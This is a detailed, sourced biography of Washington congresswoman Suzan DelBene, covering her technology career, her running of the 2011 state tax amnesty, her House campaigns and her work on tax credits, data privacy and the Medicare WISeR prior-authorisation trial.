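# Suzan DelBene: a career from Microsoft to the US House of Representatives

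## Education and career in technology, to 2009

Suzan DelBene is a Democratic politician from Washington State and a former technology executive. She has represented Washington's 1st district in the US House of Representatives since November 2012. She sits on the Ways and Means Committee, which handles tax law, trade, Social Security and much of Medicare, and on its Trade, Tax and Oversight subcommittees, according to her office's *Legislative Accomplishments* (2026). Since January 2023 she has also chaired the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the House Democrats' campaign organisation, including through the 2024 and 2026 elections. On 4 December 2026 Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, announced that she would become Deputy to the Speaker, a new post in which she will support newly elected Democrats from January 2027.

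The House, the larger chamber of Congress, has 435 voting members, each elected from a single district every two years. The members elect a Speaker, who largely decides which bills come to a vote. Because members nearly always vote with their party, the majority party in effect picks the Speaker. Democrats won the majority in November 2026. DelBene's district includes parts of King and Snohomish counties near Seattle, according to her office's *Press Kit*. Under earlier boundaries, it extended north to the Canadian border.

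### Biology at Reed, business at the University of Washington

DelBene studied biology at Reed College, a liberal arts college in Portland, Oregon, and paid for it partly with student loans and work-study jobs. Sources disagree about her degree. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles politicians' records, lists a bachelor of science and the years 1979 to 1983. The Catt Center's *Suzan DelBene*, in Iowa State University's archive of women's political speeches, lists a bachelor of arts and the year 1982, citing the website Ballotpedia.

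The better evidence points to DelBene receiving a bachelor of arts from Reed College in 1983. Reed's magazine has twice placed her in the class of 1983, in a report on an alumni event (Reed College, 2014) and in *Alumni Win Key Elections in 2022* (Waldroupe, 2022). A class year doesn't prove that she received a degree that year, but the official Biographical Directory of Congress also lists a B.A. in 1983, in the entry reprinted on Voteview's *DELBENE, Suzan K. (1962-)*. A recent Reed College catalog includes biology among the majors for its bachelor of arts, though this doesn't establish what Reed awarded in 1983. DelBene's staff also wrote "BA in biology" in her office's *Full Biography* in 2022.

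After Reed, she went into laboratory work. According to the 2022 biography and her campaign website (DelBene for Congress, *About*), she started in immunology research. An earlier House biography, from 2013, lists "the biotechnology industry" instead (her office's *About Suzan*). None of the three includes an employer or a date, and Vote Smart's list of her jobs begins in 1989, so little is known about her first years after college.

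The Foster School of Business' *Suzan DelBene* and the Biographical Directory both give 1990 as the year of her MBA from the University of Washington. Vote Smart dates her studies there from 1988 to 1990, which would mean that she joined Microsoft about a year before she finished. Waldroupe reported that she and her husband, Kurt DelBene, had both served on Reed's board of trustees, and that their $1 million gift helped start its computer science programme in 2016.

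### Microsoft and drugstore.com, 1989 to 1999

When DelBene joined Microsoft, its main business was software for personal computers. She stayed until 1998, and in that time the company released Windows 95, the operating system that ran most new PCs of the mid-1990s, and Internet Explorer, its web browser. She worked on both, in product management (deciding what a product should offer and to whom) and business development (making deals with other companies). Quain (2004), in *Microsoft Gets New Mobile Helmer*, described her as a former marketing and business development manager in the Windows and Internet Explorer groups.

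She also handled marketing and sales training for Microsoft's own websites and online services. Vote Smart lists one title for all nine years, director of marketing and business development in the Interactive Media Group, which was presumably her last. In these commercial jobs, she worked on what the software should do for customers and how to sell it, but did not write it.

In 1998 she left for drugstore.com, a new company that sold medicines, toiletries and other pharmacy goods online, to become vice president of marketing and store development. Vote Smart lists her there until 1999. DelBene's campaign calls her the "original" holder of that post and credits her with helping to start the company. Quain, writing about five years later, says only that she took "a vice president position during the Internet frenzy". The two accounts are compatible, since an early executive can help start a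 company without being its founder.

### Nimble Technology, 2000 to 2003

DelBene became chief executive of Nimble Technology, a Seattle company, in 2000. Alon Halevy and Dan Weld, who taught computer science at the University of Washington, had started it in June 1999 with Linden Rhoads, a former internet executive, to sell technology from a five-year research project in their department. Three venture capital firms invested a total of $30 million in the company, according to The Seattle Times' *California firm buys Seattle's Nimble*.

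The research dealt with a problem most large organisations have. Their records sit in separate databases that different departments bought at different times, each with its own layout. An insurer might keep addresses in one, claims in another and scanned letters in a third. Anyone with a question that involves all three needs either a programmer to write a link between them or a central copy of everything, which starts going out of date as soon as it is made.

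Nimble's product left the data where it was. Its core was a query engine, a program that takes a question and fetches the answer, built on the data format XML. An XML file is ordinary text in which a named label surrounds each item, such as a "surname" label around "Garcia". Labels can sit inside other labels, so the format can hold both a row from a table and a document too loosely structured to fit in one. According to CRN's *Actuate Acquires Nimble Technology*, the engine used XQuery, a language for querying XML data, and could reach several sources at once.

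An engine of this kind lets a user query several databases as if they were one. It breaks the user's question into parts and sends each database a request in a form it accepts. The answers come back in different layouts, so the engine converts them to XML with common labels, joins related records and returns one result.

Nimble, for example, proposed a system to the Department of Homeland Security that would help officials approve visas using databases at the FBI, the CIA and the Immigration and Naturalization Service. An official could enter an applicant's name once and see whatever the three agencies held, without the agencies having to merge their files. Setting up such a system is laborious. If one agency files people under "surname" and another under "last name", somebody has to tell the engine that the two mean the same thing, and has to do this matching again for every new source.

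Nimble Technology lacked customers. In February 2002 it announced that Judith Teson, a software sales executive who had worked at IBM, was joining its board, and DelBene said Teson would help in "accelerating our sales and marketing efforts". By July 2003 Nimble had invitations to take part in some government pilot projects but no contracts from them. Matt McIlwain, a board member from Madrona Venture Group, which had invested in Nimble, told The Seattle Times that the company was not yet bringing in more cash than it spent.

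That month Actuate, a maker of business reporting software in South San Francisco, bought Nimble for less than $10 million, under a third of what investors had put in. Actuate kept about 13 of Nimble's 30 employees, all developers in Seattle; DelBene was not among them. CRN reported that Actuate planned to build Nimble's technology into its own product over six to nine months and had no plans to keep selling Nimble's software separately. That summer, Business Objects agreed to pay $820 million for Crystal Decisions, a larger company in the same business.

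Nimble was a failure for its investors, though its technology was good enough that another company wanted it. It is hard to judge how much DelBene, as chief executive, was responsible for the outcome. McIlwain blamed the market, which he thought would take a long time to develop, but he was explaining a loss that involved his own firm's investment decisions. DelBene's House and campaign biographies mention the job at Nimble but not how it ended.

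### Microsoft's mobile division and Global Partnerships, 2004 to 2009

About half a year later she returned to Microsoft. Quain reported in February 2004 that the company, after a search of several months, had hired her as vice president of marketing for its phone and handheld-organiser software. She replaced Juha Christensen, whom Microsoft had listed as corporate vice president for Windows Mobile marketing.

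Windows Mobile was an operating system for phones. Microsoft supplied the software, other companies built the handsets and mobile operators sold them, so marketing it meant winning over manufacturers and operators as well as the public. Microsoft (2006) published an interview with DelBene during that year's mobile industry conference in Barcelona. She said Microsoft had gone from one device in one European market three years earlier to working with 102 operators in 55 countries and 47 device makers. She put the previous year's sales at 6 million handsets. Much of the interview was about Direct Push, which delivered email to a phone as soon as it reached a company's server. Earlier phones had to collect email on a schedule. The same package of features let employers wipe lost phones remotely.

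These figures came from a marketing executive in her company's publicity, but the accounts also show growth. Microsoft's *To our shareholders, customers, partners, and employees* reports that revenue in the Mobile and Embedded Devices Division rose 44% in the 2006 financial year, the fastest rise of any division. Microsoft also reported that the division made a profit for the full year.

Windows Mobile's success did not last long. In 2007 it had 13% of the world smartphone market, second to Symbian's 65%, according to *Mobile, Online Reorganized* (2008), an analysis by the research firm Directions on Microsoft. Apple launched the iPhone in the middle of that year, and by the last quarter it had 28% of the US market, compared with 21% for all Windows Mobile phones combined. DelBene left Microsoft in 2007.

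DelBene's last post before politics was as an advisor to Global Partnerships, in 2008 and 2009. The nonprofit supports microfinance in Latin America, which provides very small loans to people too poor to borrow from an ordinary bank. Vote Smart lists her as "strategic advisor" and her House office as "senior advisor". Both titles suggest that she advised the organisation's leaders rather than running it herself.

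### Her Microsoft titles and the "12 years"

DelBene later made her business career one of her main arguments to voters, and descriptions of her second spell at Microsoft vary a good deal. The boldest is in *New Dem of the Week* (2014), a profile by the New Democrat Coalition, the group of centrist, business-friendly House Democrats that she later chaired.

| Date | Description of her mobile job | Source |
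|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Vice president of marketing | Quain |
| February 2006 | Corporate vice president of marketing, Mobile and Embedded Devices Division | Microsoft |
| 2013 | Corporate vice president of the mobile communications business; ran worldwide sales, marketing and product management | Office of Congresswoman Suzan DelBene |
| 2014 | "Led the company's mobile communications business" | New Democrat Coalition |
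| 2022 | Corporate vice president of the mobile communications business | Office of Congresswoman Suzan DelBene |

The 2014 version is wrong if "led" means that DelBene was in charge, because Pieter Knook headed the division. He was its senior vice president by October 2003, according to the heading of his remarks to Microsoft's partners (Knook (2003), in *Speech Transcript*), and he still headed it in March 2006, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Who's Driving Microsoft's Home Entertainment Strategy?* (2006). The same firm dated his leadership of Microsoft's mobile phone work from early 2002 until he left in February 2008, which covers all of DelBene's second spell.

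The title in the 2013 and 2022 biographies is genuine. Microsoft's own web page about DelBene had the heading "Corporate Vice President, Mobile Communications Business", and probably dates from after the division changed its name. The title is easy to misread as meaning that she ran the mobile business, but Knook ran it and she was a corporate vice president in it. Corporate vice president was a rank, one below senior vice president, and Microsoft (2008) promoted seven people to it in a single day. In the same announcement, the company gave Knook's old role to Andy Lees, as senior vice president in charge of development, marketing and sales.

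The remaining claim is that she ran worldwide sales, marketing and product management. She certainly ran marketing. Product management is plausible, because the marketing job included it in January 2008, when Microsoft appointed Todd Peters corporate vice president of marketing under Knook. Worldwide sales appears only in accounts from DelBene's own side, and neither of the two descriptions from the time includes it. Her job may well have grown after the 2006 interview, however, which would also explain why "marketing" dropped out of the title.

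The "12 years at Microsoft" in DelBene's official biographies matches Vote Smart's dates, which give nine years from 1989 to 1998 and three from 2004 to 2007. Vote Smart's list has no months, so the true total could be somewhat more or less, and it has at least one error, since it shows her at Nimble until 2004. Quain's "nearly a decade" for her first period at Microsoft is consistent with these dates.

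The New Democrat Coalition said DelBene spent 12 years at Microsoft "as a senior executive", which cannot be right if she joined while still studying for her MBA and spent part of the 1990s as a manager. Her office's current press kit claims "over a decade as a successful executive and entrepreneur" in addition to the 12 years at Microsoft. Her listed jobs elsewhere, at drugstore.com, Nimble and Global Partnerships, total about five years, or perhaps seven on a generous count. Reaching a decade requires counting some of the Microsoft years twice or including her laboratory work in the 1980s.

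## The state revenue department and the campaigns of 2010 and 2012

DelBene first ran for office in 2010, in Washington's 8th district, which covered the eastern parts of King and Pierce counties. She challenged Dave Reichert, a Republican and former county sheriff who had won the seat in 2004. A Democrat had some reason for hope, since Barack Obama had carried the district by 57% to 42% in 2008, according to Seattle Met's *PubliCola Picks Suzan DelBene in the 8th Congressional District* (2010). But Darcy Burner, another Democrat who had worked at Microsoft, had lost to Reichert twice.

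DelBene campaigned on the economy and her business career. Daily Kos (2010), a liberal blog, quoted her as saying, "I understand what it takes to create a job. This isn't a theoretical exercise." Reichert had voted against the Democrats' economic stimulus, health care and banking laws. But he had voted with Democrats on a climate bill and a ban on discrimination over sexual orientation, which probably helped him in a district that leaned Democratic in presidential years.

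### The top-two primary and the 2010 result

In Washington's August primary, all the candidates for an office appear on one ballot, each listed with the party he or she prefers, and voters may choose any one of them. The two with the most votes advance to the November election, even if both belong to the same party. In most states, each party chooses its own nominee instead.

This system allowed The Seattle Times to make an odd endorsement in August 2010, when it recommended two of Reichert's challengers, DelBene and Tim Dillon, a Republican town councillor. The Stranger's *Seattle Times Slaps Reichert* (2010) quoted the editorial, which called Reichert "unstudied" and complained that he could not explain his objections to the banking bill. Reichert came first in the primary and DelBene second. In October the newspaper endorsed DelBene over Reichert in an editorial that the King County Democrats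 (2010) reposted.

Reichert won in November by 161,296 votes to 148,581, or 52.0% to 48.0%, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *November 02, 2010 General Election Results* (2010). King County cast about 80% of the votes, but he led there by only 827 votes. Nearly all of his margin came from Pierce County. DelBene had put her headquarters in the south of the district and concentrated on Pierce, as Daily Kos reported, but she won only 40.6% of the vote there. Nationally, her party lost 63 House seats and its majority that year.

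### Director of the Department of Revenue

On 30 November 2010, four weeks after the election, Governor Christine Gregoire, a Democrat, named DelBene director of the state Department of Revenue. Gregoire cited DelBene's business experience, according to the Associated Press article *Gov. Gregoire appoints Suzan DelBene to cabinet*. DelBene started on 16 December.

Washington had no personal income tax, and its voters had rejected one that same month. The department collected the taxes the state relied on instead, which made up 97% of general fund revenue in the 2007–09 budget period, according to the Washington Economic and Revenue Forecast Council's *Washington State Economic and Revenue Forecast* (2011). In the 2010 fiscal year, the retail sales tax supplied 47.3% of the fund, the business and occupation tax 19.0% and the state property tax 13.3%.

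The business and occupation tax applies to a company's gross receipts, meaning everything it takes in before subtracting costs. At the 2010 retail rate of 0.471%, a shop with $1 million in sales owed $4,710 whether it made a profit or a loss.

Gregoire wanted DelBene to simplify this system for small businesses. Local sales tax rates varied across 300 location codes, the business and occupation tax had more than 50 classifications, and 39 cities had their own version of that tax, according to the Bellevue Reporter's *Suzan DelBene named new director of state Department of Revenue*. The post also gave her a seat on the six-member council that approves the state's official revenue forecasts.

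Luke Esser, the state Republican chairman, questioned whether DelBene would be friendly to business, because she had opposed extending federal tax cuts to individuals earning more than $200,000 and couples earning more than $250,000. She said she wanted to "do everything possible to help business thrive", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Gregoire beefs up collection force for business taxes*.

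The more urgent problem was a budget gap of nearly $1 billion. On the day of the appointment, Gregoire also announced plans to hire 13 more auditors and tax examiners and to ask the legislature for a tax amnesty.

### How the 2011 tax amnesty worked

A tax amnesty is a limited period in which people who owe tax can pay it without some or all of the usual penalties. The legislature authorised Washington's first in a special session on 11 December 2010. The Washington House of Representatives passed the bill 93–0, according to its *House Bill Report SSB 6892* (2010), and the Senate vote was also unanimous.

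The law covered unpaid business and occupation tax, public utility tax, and sales and use taxes due before 1 February 2011. (Use tax applies to goods on which the buyer paid no sales tax, such as many purchases from other states.) Businesses that had never registered with the state could take part. Those that had ever received a penalty for tax evasion or faced prosecution over unpaid tax could not. To qualify, a business had to:

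1. apply by 18 April 2011 and file all its overdue returns for the taxes concerned;
2. pay those taxes in full by the end of April;
3. file and pay on time every return that fell due during the amnesty;
4. give up any right to a refund of the tax or a challenge to it.

In return, the department waived the interest, which ran at 3% a year in 2010 and 2011, and most penalties, such as those for filing late, paying late or failing to register. Normally it could waive a penalty only when the cause was beyond the taxpayer's control. Businesses that were up to date on 25 November 2010 got no waiver on tax that came due after that date, so they had nothing to gain by delaying payment until the amnesty began.

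### Who deserves credit for it

DelBene ran the amnesty but did not design it. In 2009 the State Auditor's office identified Washington as one of four states that had never held one, according to a report by the Washington Department of Revenue. Gregoire asked the department to explore the idea, and its staff studied other states' amnesties and proposed a bill. They set up a team to run the programme the day before Gregoire announced DelBene's appointment, and the law passed five days before DelBene started work. The auditor, Brian Sonntag, later cited the amnesty's proceeds when he asked legislators to restore his budget, Seattle Weekly reported.

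DelBene has a better claim to credit for how the department carried out the amnesty, though she shares that credit with the staff. They tested a draft application form on taxpayers, found it too difficult and replaced it with a single page. DelBene voiced a radio advertisement that the department placed on 145 stations. Staff also sent businesses, often unasked, quotes of what they would owe, and 95% of those who received one applied. The Federation of Tax Administrators, an association of revenue departments, praised the quotes as "an innovation" because they showed debtors how much the state could forgive.

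The amnesty programme received a thousand applications on its last day, and staff had nine working days to process the backlog before payment was due. The department denied 3,631 applications, most often because the business had filed another return late during the amnesty. About 410 businesses appealed, which delayed other hearings, and auditors postponed some of their scheduled work. DelBene said in Governing's *Anatomy of a Tax Amnesty* that a two-month amnesty would have been long enough and that the department should have left more time for review at the end.

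### How much of the $345 million was new

The department had expected the amnesty to raise about $28 million for state and local governments. DelBene (2011) wrote on a state blog that businesses had paid only $12.6 million by late March. Most of the money came in the final weeks. The first full count, which the Tacoma Daily Index reported in May, was $320.7 million.

The Washington Department of Revenue's final figure was $345.8 million, so the $345 million in DelBene's official biography is accurate. The state's general fund received $284.0 million of it, cities and counties $61.3 million, and other state accounts the remaining $0.5 million. The department waived $91.0 million in penalties and interest.

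DelBene stressed the help to small businesses, and three-quarters of the businesses that received amnesty had gross income below $1 million. But companies with gross income of at least $100 million paid 62% of the money collected, and businesses from outside Washington paid 73%. One company paid tens of millions of dollars, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Tax amnesty pays off in Washington state* (2011). State law kept the company's name secret.

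The state would have collected much of this money later anyway. In June 2011 the Washington Economic and Revenue Forecast Council cut its forecast for the next two-year budget by $164.5 million, because businesses that had used the amnesty would no longer be paying those debts through audits, penalties and interest. Cornfield (2011), in *No relief as state revenue forecast comes in with $575 million drop*, also attributed this sum to lost payments from late taxpayers. Subtracting it from the general fund's $284.0 million leaves a net gain of about $120 million by mid-2013. That estimate depends on a forecast, and the gain still includes any debts the state would have collected after 2013.

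The clearest new money was $29.9 million from businesses that had never registered, had stopped reporting or had closed their accounts. The department expected them to pay another $5 million to $6 million a year after that. Even some of this money might have come in without an amnesty, since the department had a unit that looked for unregistered businesses.

That leaves roughly $90 million of the general fund's share, if the $164.5 million and the $29.9 million do not overlap. Some of it may have been tax the state would never otherwise have collected. For instance, some companies settled disputes they could have continued on appeal, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Tax-amnesty windfall could speed budget deal*.

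Early payment still helped the state, which was short of money that spring. Gregoire said the general fund's share was $182 million more than the state had planned on (Davis, 2011, *Tax amnesty produces more than expected*). Legislators were then in another special session, trying to agree on a budget.

The department attributed the result largely to this being Washington's first amnesty, and doubted that another short one would raise much. DelBene agreed: "Amnesty is not a well you can go back to whenever you are thirsty." Still, bills for a new amnesty were before committees in both chambers in March 2026, according to Nelson (2026) in *Final Push for Tax Amnesty and Voluntary Disclosure Program Legislation*.

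### Two elections on one ballot, 2012

Washington gained a tenth House seat after the 2010 census, so a bipartisan commission redrew the state's districts. The old 1st district included parts of King, Snohomish and Kitsap counties. The new one left out Kitsap and extended north through Skagit and Whatcom counties to the Canadian border. The commission aimed to give the region a "swing" district that either party could win, according to a Seattle Times editorial in DelBene for Congress' *The Seattle Times Endorses Congresswoman DelBene in the 2016 Primary* (2016).

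Jay Inslee, the Democrat who had represented the 1st district since 1999, resigned in March 2012 to concentrate on running for governor. Under the US Constitution only an election can fill an empty House seat, so the state added a special election to the November ballot. The winner would represent the old district for the last weeks of Inslee's term. The regular election was for a full two-year term in the new district. People in Kitsap County could vote only in the special election, and people in Whatcom County only in the regular one. People who lived where the old and new districts overlapped could vote in both.

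DelBene ran in both. In the August primary for the full term, she faced four other Democrats, including Burner, and one Republican, John Koster, a Snohomish County councillor. Koster won 44.9% of the vote, DelBene 22.5% and Burner 13.9%. Koster's lead was misleading because the five Democrats together won 53%. His place in the top two was secure, so the Democrats were in effect competing for the other place.

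DelBene spent $2.8 million of her own money on the campaign, in which she raised more than $4 million. The contest became the most expensive congressional race in the state's history. Personal wealth is especially useful in a crowded primary, where candidates of the same party compete for the same donors. Its effect on this race is hard to judge, since she had also run a close race two years earlier and could point to the tax amnesty.

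SurveyUSA polls put her 17 points behind Koster in May, 4 behind in September and 3 ahead in late October. She won both elections on 6 November.

| | Special election | Regular election |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Old 1st district | New 1st district |
| Term | Until 3 January 2013 | Two years from 3 January 2013 |
| DelBene | 216,144 (60.4%) | 177,025 (53.9%) |
| Koster | 141,591 (39.6%) | 151,187 (46.1%) |

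DelBene faced the same opponent on the same day in both races, so the gap of 6.5 percentage points between her results is a fair measure of how much harder the new boundaries made the seat for a Democrat to win. She won 57.6% of the vote in the part of Kitsap County that the district lost, but only 44.0% in the part of Whatcom County that it gained. Her share for the full term was close to the Democrats' combined share in the primary, which suggests her party's voters largely united behind her.

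Because she won the special election, DelBene took the oath on 13 November 2012, about seven weeks before the full term began. Most of the others first elected that month took it on 3 January. The House ranks its members by length of service, so she gained a lasting advantage in seniority over all but a few of them. Seniority affects matters such as the choice of offices.

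## Work in the House: committees, the New Democrat Coalition and technology law

DelBene started on the Agriculture and Judiciary committees. Agriculture mattered to the farming counties in the north of her district, and Judiciary handled much of the law on technology and privacy. By August 2013 she also sat on Judiciary's subcommittee on courts, intellectual property and the internet, according to Roll Call's *Internet Subcommittee Member Reports Selling $1M-$5M of Microsoft Stock* (2013).

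Her main early result came from her work on the Agriculture Committee. She was the only member from Washington State on the conference committee for the 2014 farm bill, the group of representatives and senators who merged the two chambers' versions into one. The final law included $200 million for her proposal to expand job training for people who receive food assistance, according to her congressional office. About $22 million of that was for Washington State.

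In 2017 she moved to Ways and Means. A 2019 press release that The Ponder News reposted also lists her on a select committee on modernising Congress. In the 2021–2022 Congress, when Democrats held the majority, she was vice chair of Ways and Means and sat on its tax and trade subcommittees.

The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, where the Ways and Means Committee writes them. Any House member can introduce a tax bill, but few reach a vote unless the committee takes them up. Committee members question officials at hearings, propose amendments, and vote on whether to send a bill to the full House. The chair, who comes from the majority party, sets the agenda. A vice chair has the much smaller power of presiding when the chair is away.

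### The child tax credit and the housing credit

DelBene was a leading supporter of a larger child tax credit. In 2020 the credit cut a family's tax bill by up to $2,000 per child, but the poorest families got only part of it or nothing, because the amount depended on their earnings. For 2021 only, the Democrats' pandemic relief law raised the credit to $3,600 for a child under six and $3,000 for an older one, and gave the full amount even to families with no income. The government paid half of the money monthly from July to December.

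DelBene wanted to make the expanded child tax credit permanent. Her office said that, by one estimate, this would cut child poverty in half. Congress let the expansion lapse at the end of 2021. A Republican tax law in 2025 raised the ordinary credit to $2,200 but did not restore the monthly payments or the full amount for the poorest families.

She has had more success with the low-income housing tax credit. The federal government gives each state credits, which state agencies award to developers who agree to keep rents low. Developers usually pass the credits to investors in return for construction money. DelBene proposed giving states more credits and letting projects qualify with less financing from tax-exempt bonds. Her office cited an estimate that the stronger credit would build or preserve 2 million more affordable homes over ten years, including 66,000 in Washington State.

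The 2025 tax law made both kinds of change, permanently raising the states' supply of low-income housing tax credits by 12% and cutting the share of a project that tax-exempt bonds had to finance from 50% to 25%. DelBene and every other House Democrat voted against the bill, although it enacted part of her housing plan.

### Chairing the New Democrat Coalition

DelBene chaired the New Democrat Coalition from January 2021 to January 2023. The coalition is a voluntary group with no formal power over bills, so its influence comes from its members' votes. In 2021 it had 95 members, more than 40% of House Democrats, according to the New Democrat Coalition's *NDC Chair Suzan DelBene Meets with President Biden*. The chair speaks for the group, negotiates with party leaders and the White House, and announces which bills it endorses. DelBene called its members "majority makers", meaning the party's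 majority depended on the seats they won.

That majority was so small that a handful of Democrats could block any bill the Republicans opposed. This gave power to both the coalition and the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the group of left-leaning House Democrats. The caucus's chair, Pramila Jayapal, represented Seattle, next to DelBene's district.

The two groups disagreed in 2021 over which of President Joe Biden's main economic bills to pass first. The infrastructure bill, which had already passed the Senate with votes from both parties, put about $1 trillion into roads, bridges, public transport, water and high-speed internet. The Build Back Better Act covered childcare, paid leave, health care and climate change. Republicans opposed it, so it needed the vote of every Democratic senator.

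DelBene supported both bills. In August she called for "long-term, robust, well-executed investments" in the most urgent priorities (New Democrat Coalition, 2021). In practice, this meant funding fewer programmes for longer. When the coalition later endorsed the infrastructure bill and the outline of Build Back Better, she said that "our communities need these investments now". The coalition wanted Congress to pass both as quickly as possible.

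Jayapal and her allies refused to vote for the infrastructure bill until they were confident that Build Back Better would follow. Centrists wanted the infrastructure bill most, so progressives thought that passing it alone would remove the centrists' reason to bargain. The Intercept (2021) reported that Jayapal rejected passing Build Back Better "down the road", writing "That wasn't the deal". If the infrastructure bill went ahead alone, she said, Democrats would "leave behind childcare, paid leave, healthcare, climate action" and more (Johnson quoted her statement in full). In an interview reported by Common Dreams (2021), she also argued that progressives were defending Biden's agenda, since 96% of Democrats in Congress agreed with them.

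Progressives had reason to worry. Joe Manchin, a centrist Democratic senator from West Virginia, said he was not persuaded to support a bill larger than $1.5 trillion, according to The Daily Beast's *Highway to Nowhere*. Speaker Nancy Pelosi postponed the infrastructure vote at the end of September.

The House passed the infrastructure bill on 5 November by 228 votes to 206, according to the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation. DelBene and the rest of her coalition voted for it. Two weeks later the House passed Build Back Better, which extended the larger child tax credit for one year, far short of the long-term funding DelBene had wanted.

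In December Manchin announced he would vote against Build Back Better. DelBene said it was too important "to throw in the towel" on negotiations, according to the New Democrat Coalition. In August 2022 Congress passed a smaller law, the Inflation Reduction Act, which funded climate and health care measures but not childcare, paid leave or the child tax credit.

Jayapal was therefore largely right about which programmes Democrats would leave behind. Holding out longer may not have saved them, however. Manchin objected to the size and content of Build Back Better, and a longer delay might also have kept the infrastructure law from passing.

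### The federal privacy bill

DelBene's early work on privacy dealt mainly with the government's access to people's data. In her first full term she called for more oversight of the National Security Agency, which had collected Americans' phone records in bulk. On 27 April 2016 she spoke in support of the Email Privacy Act. A 1986 law let investigators get emails more than 180 days old from a provider without a warrant, and the bill would have required one. The House passed it unanimously that day, but the Senate never did.

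DelBene's main proposal on companies' use of data is the Information Transparency and Personal Data Control Act. She introduced it with Hakeem Jeffries in September 2018 (Martin, 2018, *Proposed Bill Intends to Protect Consumer Privacy; Suzan Delbene Quoted*) and reintroduced revised versions in 2019 and 2021. The 2021 version, *H.R. 1816* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021), is the most developed.

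The bill would have required companies to get a user's express opt-in consent before selling or sharing "sensitive" information. This included health and genetic data, financial account numbers, precise location, private messages, immigration status, religious beliefs, web browsing history and anything about a child under 13. For other personal data, companies would only have had to let users opt out.

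The opt-in rule had a broad exception for uses that a reasonable user would expect. A weather app, for example, could probably have used a phone's location to show the local forecast without separate consent, but it would have needed consent to sell that data to an advertiser. The exception also covered internal research to improve products, and marketing as long as users could opt out.

The 2021 bill had several means of enforcement:

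- **Audits.** Companies that handled sensitive data on more than 250,000 people a year would have had to hire an independent auditor every two years and publish whether they had passed. The 2018 version required yearly audits, according to Next TV's *Dems Debut New Opt-in Privacy Bill*.
- **The Federal Trade Commission (FTC).** This consumer protection agency would have written the detailed rules and punished violations, after giving companies 30 days to fix unintentional ones. The bill told it to hire 500 more staff and authorised $350 million, though Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law.
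- **State attorneys general.** A state's chief legal officer could have sued if the FTC had not acted within 60 days, but only for a court order against the company, not for damages.

The most disputed part was preemption, by which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Benton Institute's *Rep DelBene Introduces National Consumer Data Privacy Legislation* described the bill as overriding "conflicting state laws", but the bill's text barred states from keeping or adopting any law "related to the data privacy" of the companies it covered, whether or not that law conflicted with the federal rules. It exempted laws on data breaches, biometric data such as fingerprints, wiretapping and public records.

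### Objections and DelBene's reply

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had advised DelBene's office on a draft, said that she had "watered down" the bill before introducing it. The group praised the 2019 version for giving the FTC more money and the power to fine companies for a first offence. But it argued that a federal law should set minimum protections that states can build on. The bill would have barred states from giving their residents stronger protection.

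The group also objected that individuals could not sue companies. It argued that the FTC could never pursue every violation and that state attorneys general would pursue only some of the rest. It thought the "reasonable user" exception was too vague because a company could claim that its users expected it to collect large amounts of data for targeted advertising.

DelBene replied that a single standard would be easier for people and small businesses to follow than "a patchwork of laws" (Bloomberg Government, *Democrat Renews Data Privacy Effort With First Bill of 2021*, 2021). She also told GeekWire that the United States could not help set global standards without a policy of its own. She proposed stronger enforcement by the FTC and the states instead of a right to sue.

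Her approach also gave the bill a better chance of winning votes from Republicans, who wanted preemption and opposed private lawsuits. Business groups were largely pleased, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill "a promising first step". But all 18 original cosponsors were Democrats. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which DelBene did not sit, and never came to a vote there. Jan Schakowsky, the Democrat who chaired the committee's consumer protection panel, was planning her own privacy bill.

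DelBene warned in 2021 that if Congress did not act, more states would pass their own privacy laws, making a federal law harder to agree on. At the time, only California and Virginia had broad consumer privacy laws. By August 2025, at least 19 states did, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Congress still had not passed a national law in April 2026, when House Republicans proposed one that would also override state laws (Bloomberg Government, *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*, 2026).

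### Artificial intelligence

DelBene left AI and facial recognition out of the 2021 privacy bill. She told GeekWire that Congress needed a basic privacy law first, and worried that it would never get to newer technologies without one.

Her most detailed position on AI since then concerns Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the programme, began a trial called WISeR in Washington and five other states. The trial requires prior authorisation, or Medicare's approval in advance, for certain treatments. Private contractors use AI to help review the requests, and they receive a share of the spending they prevent, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Critics say this rewards them for denying care. The Trump administration says the trial is a way to reduce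 fraud and waste.

In November 2025 DelBene and five other Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the trial, but it never came to a vote, according to Digital Health Insights. In 2026 she helped lead a letter asking the House Appropriations Committee to end the trial through a spending bill. She told Bloomberg Government's *Top Health Dem Seeks to Block AI Prior Authorization in Medicare* (2026) that a programme meant to save money was "costing us more".

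On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that WISeR counted as a rule, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. This gave opponents a new way to stop it, because Congress can cancel a new federal rule through a faster procedure. DelBene and Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, proposed a resolution to do that. Supporters had 60 days to force a vote. Their chances were poor because Republicans controlled both chambers and President Trump could veto the resolution.

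In June, Rep. Suzan DelBene's office (2026) published a letter asking for data on delays in the six states. The reported decision time was about three days at most, but according to the letter, this seemed to leave out the wait before a doctor received the number needed to submit a claim.

This campaign is only partly about AI, and DelBene's objections would largely still apply if the contractors used none. Her repeal bill would have ended all of the trial's approval requirements, including review by people, and in her letter to the Appropriations Committee she opposed "any related prior authorization model" in traditional Medicare.

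The argument over state laws returned in June 2026, when six House members from both parties released a draft AI bill that split House Democrats. It would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years but let states regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would set a "federal ceiling" instead of a minimum that states could exceed. Public Knowledge had made a similar objection to DelBene's privacy bill.

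DelBene was not one of the six, but that does not show she opposed the draft. Her privacy bill is not a reliable guide to her view either, because she accepted preemption there in exchange for national privacy rules she had written herself, and the AI draft had different terms.

### Microsoft and conflicts of interest

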